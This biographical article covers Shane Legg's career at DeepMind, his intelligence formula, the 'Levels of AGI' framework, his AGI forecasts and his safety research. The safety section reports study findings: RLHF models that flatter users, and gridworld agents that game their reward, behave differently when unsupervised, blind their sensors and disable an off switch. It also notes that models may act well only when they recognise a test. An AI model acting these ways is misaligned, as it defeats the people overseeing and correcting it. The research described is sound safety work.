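# Shane Legg at DeepMind: co-founder, chief scientist and Chief AGI Scientist

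## From co-founder to Chief AGI Scientist, 2010 to 2023

Shane Legg is a computer scientist from New Zealand who founded the London company DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. In April 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, the deep-learning team of Google Research, to form Google DeepMind. Legg was DeepMind's chief scientist before the merger and has been Chief AGI Scientist since. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which roughly means an AI that can do the range of cognitive tasks people can do. Hassabis has been the company's public face throughout, while Legg "keeps a low profile", as TIME put it in a September 2023 profile.

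### Training, and the term AGI

Legg earned his first degree at the University of Waikato and wrote a master's thesis at the University of Auckland on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction based on every computer program that could have produced the data seen so far, with more weight given to shorter programs. He then worked in software, including at Webmind, a start-up founded by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. While working as an engineer, he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and came to expect human-level AI within a few decades. According to TIME, this expectation led him to return to university, and in 2003 he began a doctorate at the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence Research in Lugano, Switzerland.

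Legg's supervisor there was Marcus Hutter, the inventor of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI applies Solomonoff's weighting to all the environments the agent might be in, and at each step chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer can run it, because the calculation covers every possible program, but it gives theorists something exact to reason about. Legg's 2008 thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence", includes a mathematical definition of intelligence. It won a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an American non-profit concerned with the risks of superintelligent machines. Legg then held a postdoctoral fellowship in finance at Lugano, followed by a research post at University College London's Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, where he met Hassabis in 2009.

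The journalist Sebastian Mallaby published a history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, in 2026. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026), a summary of an interview about the book, places the first meeting at a lecture on AI safety. In *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, the blogger David Wood (2009) described a public talk Legg gave on such matters that year, on 31 October, to about 50 people at Birkbeck College, London. The last of its 43 slides set out a scenario for the early 2020s in three assumptions and two conclusions. It is not clear whether this was the lecture Mallaby means.

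In those years most AI researchers did not share the ambition to build AGI. Each system of the time did one thing, such as recognising photographs or translating between languages. AGI meant a single program that could do all of these and also play chess, follow a physics paper or write a novel. Journal of Petroleum Technology's *DeepMind and Google*, which reprints the opening of a magazine article by Hal Hodson, defines it as a hypothetical program that performs intellectual tasks as well as a human or better. TIME uses a slightly different standard, "practically any cognitive task a human can do". Neither definition specifies which humans to compare a system with, or how many tasks it may fail and still count as AGI.

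The physicist Mark Gubrud was the first to use the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), in 1997. Legg came up with it independently in 2002, and he and Goertzel then popularised it. According to a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review, talking about AGI in the early 2000s put a researcher on the "lunatic fringe".

### The founding of DeepMind

The first money came from that fringe. Hodson's article opens with Hassabis walking on stage one afternoon in August 2010, in a conference hall beside San Francisco Bay. He began a sentence about approaches to building something, stalled, and then said "AGI". According to Millicosm's *Book Review*, a review of Mallaby's book, Legg brought Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a gathering for people who expected machine intelligence to transform the world. The date and place of the talk fit that year's summit. According to the same review, Legg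 introduced Hassabis there to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, and Yudkowsky introduced the two of them to the investor Peter Thiel, who backed the company.

This is the most specific record of Legg's part in the founding. It comes second-hand, from a reviewer's lively retelling, but it agrees with what else is known about the people Legg knew at the time. Millicosm describes Legg as Hassabis's link to the circle of Kurzweil, Hutter and Yudkowsky, with stranger and bolder opinions about AI than Hassabis. Hassabis had run a video-game studio, Elixir, until it folded, and had then taken a doctorate in neuroscience because he believed hand-written rules would never produce powerful AI. Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis and a progressive activist, had more practical interests. According to the reviewer, Legg talked about radical life extension and Hassabis about protein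 folding, while Suleyman learned from talking to nurses that they needed better pagers.

DeepMind was incorporated on 23 September 2010 under a placeholder name, Friars 2022 Limited, according to Companies House, the British register of companies. It changed its name on 15 November, the date that reference works usually give for its founding. Tom Pickthorn, a solicitor, was the director until 7 December, when Hassabis became a director and Suleyman the company secretary. None of the three founders held an office in the company before then. Newspaper reports that put the founding in 2011 are wrong.

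DeepMind issued shares on 22 December 2010 and 25 February 2011, according to filings at Companies House. Luke Nosek, a venture capitalist from Thiel's firm Founders Fund, joined the board two days before the second issue. Legg did not become a director until 23 December 2011, the same day as Suleyman and the Estonian investor Jaan Tallinn, and Companies House lists him as a director for 25 months. The register gives his occupation as "None", but it gives the same for Suleyman, so the entry is no guide to the work either of them did.

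Legg's work in the early company is thinly documented, apart from hiring. He regularly told job applicants how soon AGI might arrive and what could go wrong, to "see how they react to it", as he told TIME. Many of them found the subject "completely bonkers". Legg considered it important that recruits could think comfortably about things beyond the state of the art. The practice also let applicants know in advance what the company was for.

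DeepMind's early technical success came from a team that used reinforcement learning to train neural networks to play Atari video games. The program received only the pixels on the screen, tried actions, and learned which ones raised the score. In 2013 the team published a system that beat human players at Pong, Breakout and Enduro. Millicosm credits David Silver, Hassabis's former colleague at Elixir, with the expertise that finished the project, and does not mention Legg contributing to it.

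### The sale to Google

By then DeepMind needed more money than its backers would give. Thiel had stopped investing by late 2012 because the work had become too expensive and too mainstream, according to *Book review*, another review of Mallaby's book, posted on the forum LessWrong. Hassabis was spending half his time looking for funds in California and hated it. Elon Musk boasted about his small stake to Google's co-founder Larry Page, and Google became interested.

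Musk tried to buy the company himself. Facebook offered more than Google did, but Hassabis turned Mark Zuckerberg down after deciding that Zuckerberg could not see why AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. According to LessWrong's *Book review*, Google won mainly because it credibly promised enough computing power.

Google confirmed the purchase on 26 January 2014. City A.M. reported the price in its headline, *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal*. Other reports ranged from $400 million to $650 million, and £400 million was near the top of that range at the exchange rate at the time. The company would stay in London and report to Jeff Dean, a senior engineer at Google, with ultimate oversight by Alan Eustace, a senior vice president. Google seems to have taken control two days before the announcement. On 24 January all six directors, including Legg, resigned and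 three new ones replaced them, including an attorney whose address in the Companies House register is Google's headquarters in California. Legg has not been a director of DeepMind Technologies Limited since.

TBPN Digest lists two conditions that the founders attached to the sale: the technology would not be used for weapons, and an independent committee would oversee the deployment of AGI. Millicosm says Hassabis bargained for the committee because he did not fully trust a large corporation with what might become the most powerful technology in history. LessWrong's *Book review* says Suleyman was the DeepMind leader most eager to press Google to accept an ethics and safety board.

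The accounts of the negotiation do not suggest that the board was Legg's idea, although he later led the company's safety work. They concern Hassabis and Suleyman, and the only written record connecting Legg with the sale is the resignation of 24 January. He may well have argued for the conditions in private, but nobody has published evidence of it.

The conditions did not hold for long. Google and DeepMind declined to say who sat on the ethics board. Mallaby describes a tense oversight meeting that Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. In 2015 Musk helped to found OpenAI as a rival, and Mallaby says that Musk and Hoffman used what they had heard at the meeting. According to Millicosm, the board no longer exists and Google DeepMind's technology goes to military customers. TBPN Digest reports that Mallaby concedes Hassabis has not fully kept the commitment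 on military use.

### Chief scientist

When Legg became chief scientist is less certain than when the company was founded. TIME wrote in 2023, thirteen years after the founding, that he had held the title from the start. That may be right, but no known document from before the sale uses the title. The company register records directors and secretaries, not posts such as chief scientist.

Legg was chief scientist by January 2017, when Sam Shead of Business Insider profiled him as DeepMind's "elusive third cofounder" and described his work there. A large part of the job was supervising recruitment. Legg also helped decide where DeepMind should concentrate its research, and he led its work on AI safety, which aims to ensure that powerful systems behave as their makers intend.

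In 2019 Legg recruited Hutter, his former supervisor, as a senior research scientist. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, told TIME for its profile of Legg that conversations with him had left her worried about her children's future, given the risks of the technology the company was developing. Her account suggests that Legg did not soften the subject for senior colleagues.

Much less is on record about his second duty, choosing research directions. DeepMind's best-known results from these years are AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Sizeable teams produced both. A chief scientist who helps choose research directions contributes to such results, but no published account separates Legg's contribution from those of Hassabis or the team leaders.

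Legg was most clearly responsible for safety. He led the AGI technical safety team, which published a series of papers in these years. He also started an internal community for staff interested in AGI, which had its own messaging channel and held meetings where members presented ideas or heard outside speakers. By 2023 it had about 600 members, roughly a quarter of all DeepMind employees. Legg described it to TIME as "just a bunch of people at DeepMind who are passionate about AGI". That was a large following for an idea that had once invited ridicule, but most employees had not joined, even though DeepMind's stated mission was to develop AGI.

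Suleyman announced in December 2019 that he was leaving for a policy role at Google. Two of the three founders, Hassabis and Legg, remained at DeepMind.

### The merger of 2023 and a new title

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its success caught Google unprepared. Google had two large AI research groups, DeepMind in London and Google Brain. On 20 April 2023 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that they would merge into one unit under Hassabis, who told Mallaby at about this time that it was "wartime". DeepMind's leaders had tried for several years to win more independence from Google, and the merger ended that effort.

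Google DeepMind (2023) published the note that Hassabis sent to staff that day. He wrote that Eli Collins would join the leadership as vice president of product, and that Zoubin Ghahramani would join the research leadership, reporting to Koray Kavukcuoglu. Kavukcuoglu would lead a new Scientific Board to oversee the progress and direction of research. Hassabis announced no new title for Legg and mentioned him only once, by first name, among the five people who would decide the board's membership over the following days: "Jeff, Koray, Zoubin, Shane and myself".

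The Jeff in that list is Jeff Dean, to whom DeepMind had reported after the sale in 2014. In the same reorganisation, Dean became chief scientist across Google's AI research, including Google DeepMind. Legg's post in 2017 had included both the title of chief scientist and the direction of research. These had now moved, at least in part, the title to Dean and the oversight of research direction to a body led by Kavukcuoglu. Legg kept the safety work.

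The new title appeared within a few months. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its list of signatories includes Legg as "Chief AGI Scientist and Co-Founder, Google DeepMind". This may be the earliest use of the title, but Legg's entry could have been added or changed after the statement was published. The Center was still changing the list after May, since it includes a co-founder of xAI, a company that Musk announced only in July 2023. The earliest firm date found is 28 July 2023, by which time DeepMind's own website used the title. TIME used it in September and linked the change to the merger.

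Neither Hassabis's note nor the TIME profile includes a reason for the change, and no other public explanation from Google has come to light. The most likely reason is that the merged unit had no room for two chief scientists and Dean was more senior at Google. The "AGI" in Legg's new title fits the work he had been doing since 2002, though it is an inference that anyone chose it for that reason. The title did not put him in charge of building the company's main product. In September 2023 that was Gemini, Google's largest AI model yet, and Hassabis was leading its development himself, with help from Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who had come out of retirement to work on it.

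## The 2023 "Levels of AGI" paper and Legg's forecasts

In 2007, long before AGI appeared in his job title, Legg and Hutter published a formula for machine intelligence that covers every possible agent but that no computer can evaluate. In 2023 he and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind published "Levels of AGI", which offers a more practical grid for grading AI systems against people. Over the same years he repeatedly forecast when AGI would arrive, and the meaning of those forecasts depends on how capable a system he had in mind.

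### A formula for intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter looked for what experts' informal definitions of human intelligence had in common, and summarized it as a general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They modeled whatever has this ability as an agent, which takes in observations and chooses actions. After each action, the environment returns a new observation and a reward, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. Like animal psychologists who use food, Legg and Hutter used rewards because a tester cannot assume that a rat or a machine will understand instructions.

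Their measure adds up an agent's success over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

π is the agent and Υ(π) is its intelligence. E contains every environment that a computer program could describe, including ones with an element of chance, whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, a number between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long gets a weight of 2^(−10), or 1 in 1,024, and each further bit halves the weight.

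Some environments must count more than others, because nobody can spread equal weight over infinitely many. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simple ones, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An intelligent person asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Specialised systems score poorly on the measure. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would collect a high reward in chess and very little anywhere else, so its total would be very low.

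The score cannot be calculated exactly because it depends on K. To be sure that a program is the shortest one that does the job, you would have to know what all the shorter programs do, but some of them run forever and no general method can tell which. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) accepted that the measure is "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation can approach the true value but never determine it exactly, and worked on a version that a tester could use. The paper lists a DeepMind address, so it is also evidence of Legg's own research in the company's first years.

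A second difficulty, which would remain even with unlimited computing power, is that the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, which Legg and Hutter called the reference machine. They argued that the choice hardly matters, because switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translation program. But an environment's weight depends exponentially on program length, so a translation program of 20 bits can change the weight by a factor of about a million. According to *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), a survey of the field, a suitable choice of machine can make any software agent rate as optimal. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the idea of judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, on which the weights are based.

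In an October 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg conceded that the reference machine is a free parameter and "an unresolved part of the whole problem". He proposed fixing the parameter by taking human intelligence in a human-like environment as a natural reference point, because we know that it exists, that it is powerful and that matching it would transform the economy. Legg had moved to comparisons with people for measuring real systems, but the formula has kept some use as a definition. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still describes progress in AI as a rise in a hypothetical Legg–Hutter score.

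### The grid

"Levels of AGI" (Morris et al., 2023) appeared the month after that interview. Meredith Ringel Morris was its first and corresponding author, and Legg was the last of the eight. "Levels of AGI" began with nine existing definitions and found something missing in each.

"Levels of AGI" sets aside three definitions of AGI that concern how a machine works or seems. The Turing test asks whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, but it mostly shows how easily people are fooled. The philosopher John Searle's "strong AI" requires a real mind, for which no agreed test exists. Gubrud's 1997 definition compares AI with the brain, but modern language models succeed without learning the way people do.

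"Levels of AGI" views definitions based on tasks more favorably. Legg and Goertzel described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. The paper, which Legg co-wrote, objects that this leaves open "what tasks?" and "which people?". Murray Shanahan's definition adds the ability to learn new tasks. Gary Marcus proposed five concrete tests, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, but passing all five might not be enough to qualify as AGI.

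Two more definitions are economic. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...", which leaves out abilities without a clear price. Suleyman suggested giving an AI $100,000 to turn into $1 million within months, a test that Morris and colleagues thought might encourage bad behaviour because it measures only profit. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI because they could handle so many subjects. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth is not enough if the answers are unreliable.

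From this review they drew six principles:

1. Judge what a system can do, whatever the mechanism. Consciousness and human-like thought are not required.
2. Measure generality and performance separately, and require both.
3. Test cognitive tasks, and also metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Physical ability is a bonus.
4. Count what a system could do, even if law, cost or caution keeps it out of use.
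5. Choose tasks that people value in real life, even when they are hard to score.
6. Define stages on the way to AGI, as the car industry has done for self-driving vehicles, instead of a single finishing line.

The grid follows from the second and sixth principles. Its rows are levels of performance, and its two columns are narrow systems, built for a defined set of tasks, and general ones.

| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow example | General systems in 2023 |
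|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software | human workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1, Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3, Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | none |
| 4, Virtuoso | 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
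| 5, Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | none |

"Levels of AGI" compares a system only with people who can do the task. It compares a system's English writing, for example, with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English, so the 50th percentile is the median of that group. To be rated at a given level, a general system must reach it on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated chatbots Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy. Those ratings are long out of date for current models, most obviously in mathematics.

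The rival definitions also fit on the grid. The claim that chatbots were already AGI corresponds to Emerging AGI, Legg's definition to Competent AGI, and OpenAI's to Virtuoso AGI, two levels above Legg's. Google DeepMind later used the levels in its 2025 safety paper to specify the systems it was preparing for.

Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale, because designers and users partly choose how much a system does alone. At level 0 people work without AI. The AI is a tool at level 1, a consultant that acts when called on at level 2, an equal collaborator at level 3, an expert that leads the work with human guidance at level 4, and an independent agent at level 5. More capable systems make the higher levels workable, but people can still choose a lower one, as when a driving examiner wants a car with no automation. The risks also change with the level, from people losing skills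 when AI is a tool to misalignment and concentrated power when it is an agent.

"Levels of AGI" predicted that fully autonomous agents would need Virtuoso AGI or better. Companies began selling less independent agents well before AI reached that level. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe several of these agents, including a version of Anthropic's Claude that could read a screen and operate a computer.

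### How many tasks are "most"?

Morris and colleagues declined to say what share of tasks counts as "most tasks." A system's rating is the highest level it reaches on at least the required share. Suppose a system performs at the 95th percentile of skilled adults on 60% of tasks and at the 40th percentile, which is below the Competent threshold, on the rest. If the required share is 60%, the system is rated Expert. If the share is any higher, the rating skips Competent and drops to Emerging, the same level as the original ChatGPT.

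A footnote in the paper supports the stricter reading. It says the required share will probably be "a very high percentage" but below 100%, since people also perform unevenly and are still considered generally intelligent. According to the main text, however, passing "the majority" of a future benchmark would be enough. The paper can therefore be cited both for and against a claim that a system is a Competent AGI.

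According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, the second of whom works at Google DeepMind, object that the grid's columns treat generality as all or nothing. They propose five degrees instead, based on the number and variety of tasks an agent has mastered. The objection is a good one, because a system that handles every kind of office work but cannot follow a film has to go into one column or the other. Morris and colleagues did suggest that developers publish the mixture of levels behind each rating, which would preserve this information, but the headline grade would still leave it out.

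The other main objection concerns who sets the tests. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that whoever defines AGI also determines when somebody can declare it achieved, and that such a declaration can move share prices and trigger regulation. The paper therefore assesses a definition partly by who wrote it, who gains from it, who certifies results and who may revise it. "Levels of AGI" is open to criticism on these counts. It was written by employees of a company building AGI, and it included no benchmark. It proposed a "living benchmark", with new tasks added over time and outsiders from many disciplines involved, but named nobody to run it and set no rule for changing the levels.

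Two later proposals supply more of the missing test. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues set the bar in *A Definition of AGI* (2025) at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard psychological model of human intelligence. They tested AI systems on these abilities and, according to Aguilera Briones, found a "jagged" profile, strong on tasks that call for knowledge and very weak at storing long-term memories.

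Google DeepMind published its own framework in March 2026, with Legg again as the last author, this time of 13. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue that existing tests, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, cover too little of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. They divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. A system and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would take the same private, independently checked tests under the same conditions. The system's score on each faculty would be the percentage of those adults it beat.

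This deals with the uncertainty over "most tasks" by requiring all ten faculties. A system at the 95th percentile on six and the 40th on four has significant weaknesses, and no choice of threshold can make it an Expert. Some of the difficulty remains within each faculty, because someone must still decide how to combine many test results into one score. The comparison group has also changed from people skilled at the task to educated adults in general, a much lower standard for specialised work. Burnell and colleagues do not place the models of 2026 on the 2023 grid. Their printed profiles describe three hypothetical systems, and they say that good tests are still lacking for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

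### The forecasts

Legg's best-documented early forecast is in a December 2009 blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009). He wrote that for ten years he had predicted "roughly human level AGI in the year 2025". When he tried to be more precise, he still put the most likely year at about 2025, but added that "my expected value is actually a bit higher at 2028", because the chance of a date in the 2030s raised the average. He gave a 90% probability that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

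Legg argued that computing power would soon stop being the limit and that the remaining problem was finding the right algorithms. He thought neuroscience already had a fair account of how the brain learns from reward, and he guessed that machine learning would produce a substitute for the cortex within ten years. In the comments, Carl Shulman objected that to give such a narrow range, Legg needed to explain why other well-informed people, such as the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, disagreed. Legg replied, "Let's hope that he's right."

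In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, Legg estimated a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, barring war or disaster. He told TIME in 2023 that he had made the 2028 prediction more than two decades earlier, though according to his own blog post he favoured 2025 at that time. The late end of his range had moved much further than the middle. In 2009 he thought a date after 2036 was very unlikely, but two years later he allowed a 10% chance of a date after 2050.

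IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved* reported that Legg repeated his forecast of an even chance of AGI by 2028 to Patel in October 2023. By AGI he meant a machine able to match people at the "cognitive things" they can usually do. It would have to pass a wide range of tests, and then people would look for something that they could typically do and it could not. If they failed, he said, "we're probably there". He named two gaps in the models of the time, understanding live video and quickly storing specific new memories, and saw no big obstacle to closing either.

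In December 2025, Legg distinguished between minimal and full AGI in a conversation with the mathematician Hannah Fry on Google DeepMind's podcast, which The Decoder reported in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, which is close to his 2023 definition. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including feats such as devising a new scientific theory or composing a symphony. He gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it. He also described a tougher search for weaknesses than before, in which teams with access to every detail of the system would look for months. Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025) lists continual learning among the remaining weaknesses, a problem closely related to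 the memory problem he had described two years earlier.

Frontier Voices' *Shane Legg*, an online profile, calls his positions "remarkably stable". His forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 has stayed the same, but if the 2011 figures had been right and he had learned nothing else, each year without AGI should have lowered that chance. If the probability is spread evenly between his 10% and 50% dates, the chance left by September 2026 would be only about 10 to 15%, yet Legg still said 50%. He must therefore have taken progress since 2011 as strong evidence that AGI was near, unless Minimal AGI is an easier target than the one he had in mind in 2011.

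### Has AGI already arrived?

In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, declared that the AGI era had begun. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that month that AGI had arrived and pointed to Astra as the evidence. Legg disagreed in an interview with the Financial Times, published as Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, its platform for essays on AGI. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, summed up the company's view at the launch as "AGI is close".

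According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese report of the interview, Legg said that companies' definitions differed, but that it was unclear whether Astra met even OpenAI's own standard of doing most economically valuable cognitive work. He thought the models could do impressive things but fell short of that standard. He kept his forecast of a 50% chance of Minimal AGI by 2028.

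This is a fair answer to Brockman, who is bound by his own company's definition, but it is weaker as evidence about Legg's definition. On the 2023 grid, OpenAI's standard belongs with Virtuoso AGI and Legg's with Competent AGI, so a model could miss OpenAI's standard and still meet Legg's. Legg's forecast implies that he did not think Astra was a Minimal AGI, but the report gives no test that it failed. He had predicted in 2009 that "sceptics will deny that it's happened when it does", and in 2026 he himself said that it had not happened.

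Aguilera Briones tested a similar claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The test applied several families of definitions to evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under definitions that count task performance alone. It failed under those that grade capabilities on a scale, use psychological tests or measure how efficiently a system learns. Under economic definitions, the result was inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone and the evidence is older than Astra, so the exercise cannot settle the 2026 argument. It does show how much of that argument could continue even if everyone agreed about what the model can do.

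Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that Hassabis also now expects AGI in two to three years, and that he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. If that is closer to Legg's full AGI than to the minimal kind, Hassabis is more optimistic than Legg, whose December 2025 estimates would put full AGI in the early 2030s.

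## AGI safety research, from early experiments to the 2025 paper

In the 2011 interview where Legg forecast human-level AI, the interviewer also asked him how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction. He replied that humans would probably die out eventually and that technology would likely play a part. He put the chance of extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said he did not think anybody had a good estimate. Because the question concerned badly made AI, this range is not an estimate of the overall risk. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen close behind.

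Legg doubted that anyone could prove AI safe before understanding how to build it. Researchers did not yet agree on what intelligence was, so he expected a purely abstract analysis to be "very shaky". He wanted much more money for the problem but thought the main obstacle was cultural, since the subject would stay on the fringe until people expected AGI in their own lifetimes. He also worried that once they did, companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

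The extinction statement that Legg signed in May 2023, reproduced in full in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), contains no probability and no remedy. He was more specific and more hopeful when he told TIME that year that he saw a 70% chance that he and others would have worked out by 2028 how to prevent AI systems from developing harmful goals of their own. He thought later work had dealt with many of the difficulties that early researchers foresaw, such as getting a machine to understand human values, and that many pessimists had failed to update their views. If solving this problem and the arrival of AGI were independent events, the 70% figure and his even odds on AGI by 2028 would imply about a 15% chance of AGI arriving by then with the problem unsolved. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about AI, told the magazine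 that the risks justified halting development.

### Learning from people's choices

By 2017 DeepMind had learning agents good enough for safety experiments. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. It is hard, for example, to turn a robot's sensor readings into a score for scrambling an egg. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) let people define the goal by choosing between examples of behaviour. Legg was the fifth of the paper's six authors, who came mainly from OpenAI and DeepMind.

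A person watches two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls a tie or declines to compare them. A neural network called the reward model learns to predict these choices by assigning a reward to each moment of a clip:

P(person prefers clip 1) = e^R1 / (e^R1 + e^R2)

R1 and R2 are the total rewards the model assigns to the two clips. If the totals are equal, each clip has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring clip a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Chess ratings convert a difference in points into a chance of winning in a similar way. Training adjusts the rewards until the probabilities fit the choices people made, assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Meanwhile, the agent learns to maximise the predicted reward, and its new behaviour supplies the next clips.

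Most of the judges were contractors who had read one or two sentences about the task. They judged less than 1% of what the agent did and took three to five seconds per comparison, so an experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, the results were uneven. In the driving game Enduro, the agent beat one trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car, but it never learned to beat the first level of Qbert.

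The method also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, for which no reward function existed, from 900 comparisons in under an hour. The evidence is limited because each benchmark result with human feedback comes from a single run, and the researchers judged the backflips themselves. People had to keep judging the behaviour as it changed, because when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score, and played endless rallies.

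Developers later applied the method to language models, calling it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a reward model learns their preferences, and further training favours answers that the reward model scores highly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2017 experiment as the source of the technique and describes one of its weaknesses. If raters prefer answers that match their own views, the model may learn to flatter. In one test the paper reports, an assistant's verdict on an argument agreed with the user's stated opinion 80% of the time.

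### A score hidden from the agent

Later in 2017, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) tested what agents do when their reward leaves out part of what people want. Legg was the last of its eight authors, all from DeepMind. Each gridworld is a board of at most 10 by 10 cells on which the agent moves one cell at a time. The agent receives a reward, R, but the researchers score it on a hidden second function, R\*, which measures what they actually want. R and R\* differ in four of the eight problems, which the paper calls specification problems. In the other four, the robustness problems, R and R\* are identical, but something else makes the task hard, such as a change in the world after training.

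The researchers trained two standard programs, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each world. Both collected plenty of reward in the specification problems and generally did badly on the hidden score:

- In one world, the short route to the goal crosses a tile that costs 30 points, but only when a supervisor is present. Both agents took the short route when the supervisor was away.
- In a boat race, moving back and forth over one tile earned as much as sailing round the course, and neither agent finished the race.
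- In a garden, the reward depended on how many tomatoes looked watered. Both agents learned to put a bucket over their heads, which made every tomato look watered.
- In a corridor with a 50% chance of interruption, A2C learned to press a button that disabled the off switch. Rainbow was indifferent to the interruptions, as theory predicted for its type of learning rule.

The robustness results were mixed. A2C handled a test with friendly and hostile opponents almost perfectly. In the lava world, reaching the goal earned 50 points, minus one for each step. After the researchers moved the safe crossing by one cell, Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C −78.5, and agents sometimes ran straight at the lava.

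The failures on the specification problems were unsurprising because neither program could work out R\*. Leike and colleagues acknowledged that the test might seem unfair, but argued that real developers will also write rewards that leave out part of what they want. They considered these problems more urgent than robustness because an agent gets more reward by becoming more robust, but gains nothing by correcting a reward for the wrong behavior. They suggested learning the reward from people as one remedy, though an agent that can tamper with its own observations might still defeat it.

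Researchers still use the gridworlds. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) presents them to language models as text. The prompts contain only the grid, the agent's identity and the available actions, to make the model explore an unfamiliar world. A model that recognised a safety test might imitate good behaviour.

### The plan of 2025

In April 2025, Rohin Shah and colleagues set out Google DeepMind's technical plan for preventing AGI from causing "severe harm", by which they mean incidents serious enough to significantly harm humanity. Shah is listed first of 30 authors, followed by 23 core contributors in alphabetical order. Legg is 26th, outside that group, so the paper is better evidence of the research programme around him than of his own work. It still has links to his earlier papers. Two of his gridworld co-authors, Tom Everitt and Victoria Krakovna, are core contributors,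 and the plan is designed for level 4 of the 2023 grid, on a par with the top 1% of skilled adults. The paper renames this level from Virtuoso to Exceptional AGI.

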